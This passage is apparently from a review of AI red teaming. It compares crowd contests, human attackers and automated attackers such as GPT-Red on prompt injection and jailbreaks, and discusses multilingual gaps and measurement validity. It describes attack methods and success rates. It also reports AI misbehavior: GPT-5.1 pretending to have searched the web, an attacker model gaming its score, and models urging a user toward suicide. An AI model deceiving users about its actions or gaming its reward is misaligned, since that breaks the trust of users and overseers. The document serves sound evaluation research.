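More recent contests have produced far more attempts by offering prizes and letting software do most of the judging. Gray Swan hosted the two in the table, in which people attacked AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions. The first comes from Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and the second from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

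| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per attempt | About 10 cents | About 15 cents |

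These contests are strong evidence that manual testing can scale in volume. The larger one averaged about 1,860 attempts per model-scenario pair, although some participants may have used software to help write their attacks. Ganguli's crowdworkers cost at least $1.54 per attack, while the prizes here came to about $0.10. The prize figure excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the results, and it is low partly because contestants work for the chance of a prize.

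The scenarios in the larger contest covered leaks of confidential data, harmful objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions. In one, a medical clerk's assistant had to protect other patients' records, and in another a sales agent had to keep the price of insulin within a legal limit. Participants eventually got every model to fail in every targeted way. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% per user session, which is why it is so much higher than the rate per attempt in the table. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%.

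Most of the 62,000 successes were probably not separate discoveries. One template, with a different harmful request inserted each time, worked on 58% of the behaviors tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked.

In the smaller contest, the 50 most active users, about a ninth of the participants, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. One person produced the most widely applicable family of attacks, 63 nearly identical submissions that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contest may therefore help more by finding a few very good attackers whom the organizers could not have identified in advance than by combining hundreds of perspectives.

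The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. An average of about 320 attempts per scenario would usually reveal a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but participants did not divide their attempts evenly, so the lack of a success in the other 24 scenarios does not show that they are safe.

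Neither contest could have relied on people to judge every attempt. In the larger one, AI systems made the first decision, and participants could appeal to human experts. Attackers had a reason to appeal when the AI systems missed a success, but nobody had a reason to challenge an undeserved one, so appeals would tend to correct only missed successes. In the smaller contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the reply concealed it. The judges assessed each attack on only one run, and when Dziemian and colleagues later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

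Saved attacks are still useful because software can repeat them on models that did not exist during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of their saved attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that can't organize a new contest after every fix can rerun the attacks from the last one, though the results have the same limitation as OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests.

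Contests are now a regular source of red teaming data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red teaming conversations, and the company uses attacks from the competitions in its own benchmarks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reports a new version focused on agents, with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan sells red teaming services, and AI developers sponsor some of its contests, so it has an interest in showing that red teaming is productive.

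### What crowds leave untested

Open red teaming can attract many participants without drawing them from a wide range of places. In 2023, Google and its partners invited the public to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* reports about 1,500 submissions in the first round. More than 70% of the participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organizers then ran a second round in Sub-Saharan Africa, recruiting participants through events and talks at developer conferences. Crucible's users were also concentrated, with 598 connecting from Singapore and 559 from the United States, partly because of events held there.

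Organizers who want wider coverage have to recruit for it. *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (Singapore AISI, 2025) describes a late-2024 exercise in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. Microsoft has since chosen a network of partners over an open crowd. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the company's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. The alliance could supply the local knowledge that Microsoft's own red team said it needed, but finding and working with such partners takes much longer than launching a public website.

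The organizers' instructions also affect the results, whoever takes part. Feffer and colleagues tested this with language models as attackers, keeping the attacking model and method the same. Changing the type of risk named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery." People may be more willing than language models to depart from their instructions, but a contest that pays for flags gives them little reason to do so.

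Crucible's users made 214,271 attempts, about three times the 70,800 needed in the earlier illustration to test all 1,200 combinations for common failures, but they covered few of those combinations. The challenges used only text and mostly concerned leaked secrets and misused tools. If those count as two harm categories, and if we generously assume that users tried all ten strategies in both deployments, the attempts covered 40 combinations, or about 3%. More than a quarter of the attempts went into a single challenge that 14 people solved. The agent contests added more realistic products and a few scenarios with screenshots, but they too set the harmful outcome in advance, and neither reports any tests with audio or video. Such data can therefore show how much additional attempts help with a fixed goal in text, but not how many of the relevant harms and modalities a crowd would cover.

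## Controlled contests between people and automated attackers

Crucible's users chose their own challenges and methods, so a fairer test would give people and software the same goals. People won such contests clearly in 2024 and less clearly in 2025. In 2026, a specially trained program appeared to outperform them, at least on one kind of attack.

### People against six automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defenses on 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard set of requests that a safe model should refuse. All four defenses were built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Most of the human attackers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. The attackers worked through a chat window, had no access to the model's internal workings, and could take as many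 turns as they liked.

Up to three people attacked each behavior, and none of them saw the others' work:

1. The first attacker had at most 30 minutes to get a harmful reply, and then rated the result.
2. If the attack succeeded only partly, a second attacker started from scratch with another 30 minutes.
3. A reviewer checked any attack that its author rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried and a second reviewer checked the new result.
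4. GPT-4o made a final check, discarding about 6% to 12% of the attacks that people had approved.

The researchers ran six published automated attacks and counted a behavior as broken if any of them succeeded. Two of the attacks used the model's internal values, which the human attackers could not see. For Cygnet, a closed system, they quoted automated results from an earlier paper.

| Defense | People | Six automated attacks combined | Average time per human success |
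|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% in the earlier paper | 16.5 minutes |

People had success rates 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than automated attackers against the three defenses tested with both in the same study. The automated results also poorly predicted how well a defense would resist people. Automated attackers had almost equally low success rates against RR and LAT, but people succeeded nearly 50% more often against LAT than against RR.

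However, all six automated attacks used a single message, whereas 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Some of the human lead may come from holding a conversation, which software can also do. Li and colleagues left out one automated attack that works over several turns because its code was not yet public. They warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They also say human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so a contest with equal budgets might turn out differently. Most of them worked for Scale AI, which sells human red teaming.

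Under the time limits, testing 240 behaviors against four defenses takes at most 480 hours with one attacker per behavior, or 1,440 hours if every behavior needs all three attackers. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time. The successful attacks alone took about 172 hours, based on the success rates and average times in the table. The work covered only one language and one modality, with the model running on its own.

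Technical subjects took longer. In a separate test, researchers asked human attackers to recover the answers to 43 questions from a model whose training was meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of 5.6 hours per question. The human attackers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points.

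### A crowd against an automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* compared human attackers with a stronger automated attacker in 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections against agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it worked.

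The automated attacker was an evolutionary search. One language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, another rated how promising each result was, and the search kept a varied pool of the best ones. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

People and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. With so few scenarios, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

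The search tried many encodings, languages and disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in its attacks. They describe this as an impression "at a glance", so it is weak evidence that software cannot invent strategies, but it suggests that the search succeeded mainly by finding a version of a known trick that worked on a particular target.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

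The crowd's 100% is the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, whereas the search had only one run at each. If a hundred people worked independently with a 5% chance each, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, though each would be a far weaker attacker than a search that succeeds 69% of the time. In the 2025 contest, usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, but that could still be a very large crowd. By the same rule, two independent runs of the search with a 69% chance each would succeed 90% of the time. Real runs wouldn't be fully independent, but Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between them and expect restarting the search to help significantly.

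Comparing the search with individuals removes the crowd's advantage but creates other problems. The three people who tried every scenario were volunteers who divided their effort unevenly. Picking the best of them after the contest also favors the humans, since the researchers did not pick the best of three searches. Averaging over all participants would instead favor the search, because open contests attract beginners and people who repeatedly submit nearly the same thing.

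People and programs also differ in cost per attempt. The crowd needed fewer queries than the search, but a query may take a person several minutes of thought, while a program may generate one for almost no money. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* cites an efficiency advantage of more than 5,000 times for language models over people on difficult challenges in AIRTBench, although the best model solved only 61% of the 70 challenges. A company with a fixed budget would want to know how many failures each method finds per dollar, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 contest held spending equal.

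Anyone who compares software with "the human success rate" could choose from several figures, even for one group of people. In the three-week contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and, together, in 100% of the scenarios in the main rounds.

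Automated attackers can also inflate their scores. When Nasr and colleagues trained a different attacker by reinforcement learning, it raised its score against one defense by repeating a string many times, which accomplished nothing useful. The researchers therefore checked the attacks by hand, which adds some human labor to the automated side of the comparison.

### A stronger automated attacker in 2026

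GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacking model whose prompts appear in the company's fixed jailbreak tests, is much stronger than the programs in the earlier contests. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that it started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practiced against a group of defending models. GPT-Red received a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders received one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI used about as much computation for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models.

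In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Perez's attacking model had in 2022. Facing many different defenders encouraged attacks aimed at each one's particular weakness. An early version's attacks often failed on models other than the intended target, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt them.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian's contest, which GPT-Red had not seen in training. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports success on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target.

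The gap between 84% and 13% probably exaggerates GPT-Red's lead over the crowd. In the original contest, people broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in more than 35% of the scenarios where they faced it. The 13% seems to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. If so, OpenAI favored GPT-Red by comparing a typical human attack with one that GPT-Red had refined through repeated tests. Nasr and colleagues erred the other way by crediting people with a win if anyone in the crowd succeeded.

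GPT-Red also had more exposure to its targets than the human contestants did. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and GPT-5.1, which joined their contest partway through, received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red had trained against a series of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, which may well have included GPT-5.1. These advantages make the size of the gap unreliable, but they probably don't explain all of it, so GPT-Red is likely a better attacker than a typical contestant on this task. It is still unknown whether it would beat several hundred people with the same access and enough time.

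The evidence on whether automated attackers find new strategies is also mixed. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a family of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. But participants in the 2025 contest had used the same family nearly 14,000 times, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red apparently found the idea independently, whereas Nasr and colleagues did not see their search find new strategies on its own.

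OpenAI later replayed the human attacks from the contest on GPT-5.6, and none worked. GPT-Red's new attacks on the same scenarios succeeded almost 4% of the time, even though GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks. But the human attacks were old, and people facing GPT-5.6 would also have written new ones.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. It has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. Li's human attackers won by using long conversations to get forbidden content, so GPT-Red's success with prompt injections doesn't overturn that result. But Li's contest used small models and automated attacks that are now obsolete, so it can't show that people are still better at this kind of attack.

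### Where people still add something

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, used both people and software to test a defense against prompt injection that shows a model any untrusted text as an image. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking it, at a cost of about $20,000, alongside two automated attackers. The researchers then tested six models against all the attacks that the experts and software had found, and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the defense reduced the share of broken cases from 97.6% to 9.5%.

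Pooling the attacks does not show which attacker did best, but it does show how badly the system fails against all the available attacks, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The human experts also had to work more narrowly in the experiment. They attacked only banking tasks, while the automated attackers also covered office tasks and a second set of tests with documents supplied by the user.

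*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares scams written by people with scams written by three language models, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the target. The human-written scams succeeded 84.3% of the time, and those from the most successful model 31.3%. The model-written scams tended to demand unrealistic sums and refer to information about the user that did not exist. But the models received only a subject area and a difficulty level, while the people had help from anti-fraud specialists. A model given the same help and a chance to test its drafts might have done much better.

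Developers still pay people to find attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the contest that supplied OpenAI's human comparison had run six times by August 2026. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a large public bug bounty that pays people for finding prompt injections in commercial agent software. This suggests that people still discover attacks worth paying for, although sponsors may also want publicity or new attacks for training.

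### Why better attackers can still cover too little

Even if people outperform automated attackers on any one goal, they can still be unable to test enough goals. Testing one of Li's defenses on 240 behaviors takes up to 120 hours with one attacker per behavior and 360 hours with three. Repeating that in four modalities and five languages would take up to 2,400 or 7,200 hours. At the rate of Zhang's experts, about $139 an hour, that would cost roughly $330,000 or $1 million.

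Suppose the company has only 360 hours for manual testing. The 240 behaviors, four modalities and five languages make 4,800 goals, and at 30 minutes each, people can attempt 720 of them. The table shows how many failures people and software would each find if the success rates from Li's contest held in every modality and language, and if software could attempt all 4,800 goals.

| Defense | Found by people in 720 goals | Found by software in 4,800 goals |
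|---|---|---|
| RR | 372 | 398 |
| LAT | 543 | 480 |
| DERTA | 633 | 3,278 |

Against RR, software would find slightly more failures than people, although it succeeds less than a sixth as often on each goal. The rates would vary in practice, and the human figures are generous because up to three people could attack each behavior. People would also save time by stopping as soon as they succeeded, but even at 15 minutes per goal, they would leave 70% of the goals untried.

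The coverage claim therefore doesn't depend on who wins these contests. Even if people still held their 2024 lead, they could be too slow to test a product with many modalities and languages. If software has also caught up on individual goals, as GPT-Red's results suggest for prompt injection, the case for testing every combination by hand is even weaker. The contests provide little evidence about the blind-spot claim, because in nearly all of them the organizers told both sides in advance which failure to look for.

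## Failures that automated testing leaves out

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that tests with preset goals can't show that human testers are unnecessary, however well the software does. An attacker can search a list of harms thoroughly without discovering that the list is incomplete.

### Searching a list and extending it

The argument has three steps:

1. A benchmark reflects the people who made it. They choose the harms, attacks and settings, and today most of them work in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions.
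2. A test built from their list rarely reveals harms that the list leaves out.
3. Automation can't fix this from inside the list. Software can reword prompts and search each category harder, but noticing a missing category usually takes familiarity with a place where that harm occurs.

If this is right, a program can be excellent at searching a list of known harms without adding anything to it. Gaikwad therefore wants evaluators to score the two tasks separately. One score would measure how efficiently an attacker finds failures within a stated threat model, and the other how quickly evaluators identify uncatalogued harms. Benchmark makers would also have to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings they leave out.

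Gaikwad draws parallels with cryptography and medicine. Academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics for about two decades. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, operating mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later recovered secret keys by measuring how long a computation took or how much current it drew. In medicine, US regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

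These cases show that experts can rely on a narrow test for decades without noticing the problem. They are weaker evidence for the third step. A program for breaking ciphers could do nothing else, whereas a language model has learned about many countries' laws, slang and politics, so a tester can ask it what a list of harms lacks. Gaikwad describes, but did not run, an experiment that could refute the claim. It would give an automated attacker an English-centered list and test whether the attacker finds harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do.

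Developers might also learn about harms missing from their list through incidents after release. Gaikwad accepts that this helps but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. If the people a product harms can't get their complaint into such a database, the developer may never add the harm to its list, even if it quickly fixes the problems it hears about.

The evidence Gaikwad cites for the second step varies in quality. Singhania and colleagues found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages, but that comparison changes both the language and the number of turns. Their method was also automated. Abdullahi and colleagues had 155 African specialists write the queries for a new benchmark and concluded that English-centered tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Their study is closer to what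 Gaikwad has in mind, because the specialists wrote new material instead of translating an old list.

### The same requests in other languages

Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 100 requests from HarmBench, which was also the source of the harmful behaviors in Li's contest. Software translated the requests from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small classifier labeled the replies safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure the model's ability rather than its safety. For example, the model reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba.

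None of the other 75 requests drew an unsafe reply in English. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 (9.3%) did, with five to eight in each language. Of those 35, 24 came from the 25 requests that HarmBench supplies with background material.

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only 0.13% of the time, according to Gaikwad. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as separate tests, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. In Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe replies, five requests that got a safe reply in English got an unsafe one, and none did the reverse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all five going this way would be 1 in 32. For the eight in Swahili or in Bengali, it would be 1 in 256. The difference is therefore probably real, at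 least as the classifier scored it. The model may still give unsafe replies in English, since a model that fails on 3.9% of such requests would have a 5% chance of passing all 75.

The main weakness is the classifier, whose labels were not checked by any speaker of the five languages. If it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless replies in those languages but none in English, the result would be the same even if the model were equally safe in all of them. Gaikwad treats the figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang, euphemism and local references that real attackers would use, but that holds only if the classifier's errors are small. The experiment also covers just one model, so it can show that such a gap may exist but not how common it is.

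Even if the result is correct, it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gaikwad argues for. Every request came from HarmBench's existing list, so the experiment found only known types of harm, in languages that the original test had left out. The probe was itself automated, and once Gaikwad had chosen the languages, the software finished in about two hours on a consumer machine. A team that already includes these languages in its threat model only has more combinations to test.

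Gaps between languages also vary by model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models with requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring each reply from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Seven models had a lower average across all four languages than in English alone, four had the same average and three had a slightly higher one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since a quarter of the full sample was in English, its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. Two of the models with no gap, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores because a separate filter blocked every request before it reached them. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese have far more training data than Yoruba, so the small gaps don't contradict Gaikwad. They suggest that results in one additional language are a poor guide to results in another.

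Automated tests can leave out settings as well as languages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined whether ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 encouraged delusional or conspiratorial thinking in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers used both the ordinary chat interface and the API, which programs use to send requests to a model. The results differed greatly between the two, yet automated tests almost always use the API. Testers could automate conversations in the chat interface too, but someone would first have to suspect that the interface affects the results.

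### How instructions shape the results

What a test finds also depends on the instructions given to the attacker. Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which the instructions differ, including their length, the expertise they require and whether they define harm.

The simulations started with instructions from five real exercises for human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the instructions named either physical harm in general, loss of life, or loss of life with emphasis on making a particular poison. This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts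 and refined them against each of five open models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | General 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
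| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help because the attacker can imitate them, whereas a formal definition may prompt a refusal. Short instructions may leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, and long ones may give it more material. However, the use of examples and definitions varied only between the five original exercises, so another difference between them could explain the results.

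The evidence on detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied how specific the instructions were. The effect depended on the harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those for a specific poison succeeded only 5.3% of the time, probably because naming the poison triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across all five targets. The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target.

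Feffer and colleagues called coverage a design decision partly because naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24. That would raise an average success rate of about 17% to about 20%, a modest absolute change. But a low failure count may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model, and an exercise can't certify that a model is free of harms testers weren't asked to look for.

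The experiment tested the second of these points only indirectly. It scored the attacks that the instructions produced, but did not test whether an attacker would notice an unrelated harm while working. Changing the kind of harm also changes the request, so part of the effect is due to some harms being easier to elicit than others. The conclusion about unlisted harms is still convincing, but it follows mostly from how such tests work.

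### When two success rates can be compared

To find out whether people or software miss more failures, one could compare their success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model fails the first condition. They reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival. But they generated 392 replies to each request with their own attack and used the most promising one, while the rival got one reply. An attack with a 1% chance per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the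 requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The scorers differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

The second condition fails if the test requests aren't harmful, because a model that answers them will seem dangerous even though its answers are harmless. The same 160 requests, which Chu and colleagues wrote to violate AI companies' policies, included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

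Scorer errors can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate of single attacks, t the share of real failures that the scorer catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate will be

t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the scorer judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scorer's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

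The same formula shows how a scorer can miss a whole type of failure. Suppose 10% of replies are failures, but half of those are of a type the scorer doesn't recognize. If it catches 90% of the others and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 5.5%. More attempts would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

Such errors can also make software look better than people. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), none of the human participants elicited a reply that the classifier scored as more likely toxic than not. The researchers saw this as evidence of automation's strength. But the classifier gave a 98.7% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans. Software that tries to raise the classifier's score will find mistakes like that one,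 whereas people will usually look for replies that are actually offensive. At least some of the software's apparent advantage may therefore have come from classifier errors.

Gaikwad also makes a doubtful comparison between the 9.3% rate and a 79% rate that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in 2023. The two experiments tested different models, so the drop doesn't measure how much training helped, though Gaikwad considers it consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training.

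Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their conditions to red teaming that aims only to find examples of failures. A tester can establish a blind spot with one confirmed failure that the automated tests could not have found, without measuring a success rate.

### Software that looks for something new

Many automated systems now aim for varied attacks as well as successful ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) presents a system that looks for strong attacks across many pairings of risk category and attack style, such as violent crime with role play. *CART* (2026) arranges tests in a grid of risk categories and model abilities, so that testers can see which combinations are still untested. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) reports more varied attacks when the attacker adopts an expert's persona. These systems may well find attacks that a person would miss. But *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*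 takes its risk categories from an existing safety classifier, and *CART* can't reveal risks or abilities that are missing from its grid.

Software can also invent attack techniques without looking for new harms. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a system that writes the code for some of its own attacks, but tests it on an existing list of 314 risk categories. Wei and colleagues score each attack for novelty but define coverage as how many of six preset threat categories the attacks reach. New techniques are useful, and Nasr's search seems to have found none, but a new way to cause a known harm doesn't add to the list of harms to test for.

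Other systems write whole test scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, uses an AI agent to play the user and simulate tools over a long conversation with the target. The developers released it because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test manually, the same point Microsoft makes about coverage. People still supply the "seed instructions", short descriptions of situations to test. The first release had 111 of these, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, on subjects such as AI agents colluding with one another. The developers say that when they write seeds, they spend most of the time brainstorming what to test, using real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Once software can run the tests, deciding what to test becomes a larger share of the human work.

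Language models can also help write test scenarios. A forum post, *AlphaPetri*, describes a small pilot in which seeds written by software did about as well as those written by people. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), human experts wrote seven example scenarios for each of 16 types of risk. A language model then generated 100 candidates per type, and the final set contains 1,072 scenarios across the same 16 types.

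AIR-BENCH Live comes closer to extending a list automatically. Its software monitors 16 sources of AI policy and legislation, breaks new rules into separate risks, and compares each risk with its existing categories. If none fits, it proposes a new one. This raised the number of categories from 314 to 335. The additions include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and autonomous cyberattacks.

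However, the 21 additions came from 31 clauses that people had already written, and a person reviews both the clauses and the proposed categories. Seventeen of the clauses were American, six were Chinese, and none came from an African or South Asian government. A harm that no legislator in the monitored places has noticed would stay off the list, so the method can reproduce the bias that worries Gaikwad. The system in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) has a similar limitation because it builds its list of risks from published safety research.

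Software can find more unexpected failures when the harm it searches for is described broadly. The tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) needs only a sentence about a type of failure, such as emotional misjudgment, to find varied examples of it. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models for failures in five broad areas, including harm to users and inappropriate behavior, and found over 1,300 patterns. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout. Another told a user whose medical bills were ruining his family to end his life. Few people would think to test a question about grout for sexual content, but the software found this failure because "inappropriate behavior" was broad enough to include it.

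This weakens Gaikwad's third step, because how much software can find depends on how broadly people write the list. But broad categories make scoring harder. In WeirdChat, an early scoring rule counted advice to apply ice to the skin as self-harm, and the search exploited errors like this. People had to review transcripts over several rounds before the scorer's labels consistently matched theirs.

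*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) reports that software found hundreds of tasks on which leading models failed systematically. One model, for instance, linked quantum computing too closely with human-level AI, which is an unexpected flaw but hardly a new category of harm.

Another approach is to compare models without naming a harm. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) agrees with Gaikwad that human-written benchmarks can test only for risks people have already thought of, but it proposes more software as the remedy. The tool compares two models' internal features and picks out those that differ, though a person still has to decide which differences are harmful. It found a feature in a Qwen model associated with Chinese Communist Party positions, and suppressing that feature made the model discuss the events at Tiananmen Square. According to a repost of *A “diff”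 tool for AI*, the feature appeared in all five repeated runs. Censorship in Chinese models was already well known, but the result shows that software can find a politically important behavior without being told to look for it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays past user conversations with a new model before release and checks its replies for misbehavior. Coverage depends on replaying enough conversations and having an auditor that recognizes the misbehavior. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI predicted how often 20 types of undesirable behavior would occur and also looked for new forms of misalignment.

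The method's most relevant finding is "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, a behavior that a red team might never have thought to test for. OpenAI explains, in a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release, and it showed up in a test made entirely from conversations with the earlier GPT-5.

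Calculator hacking is the best counterexample to the idea that automation finds only what people have described, but it was a new form of deception, which developers already considered a harm. None of these systems clearly found a category of harm that people had not already named, at least in broad terms. That standard may be too strict, since almost any failure fits under a heading as wide as "deception" or "harm to users". An unexpected failure in a familiar category is still valuable to a developer trying to fix a product.

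Replaying conversations can also get around the language problem, because users write in their own languages and bring problems that developers would not have invented. But it can't represent people who don't yet use the product, and an auditor that doesn't understand a local insult will miss it even if the conversation is in the sample.

### People's blind spots

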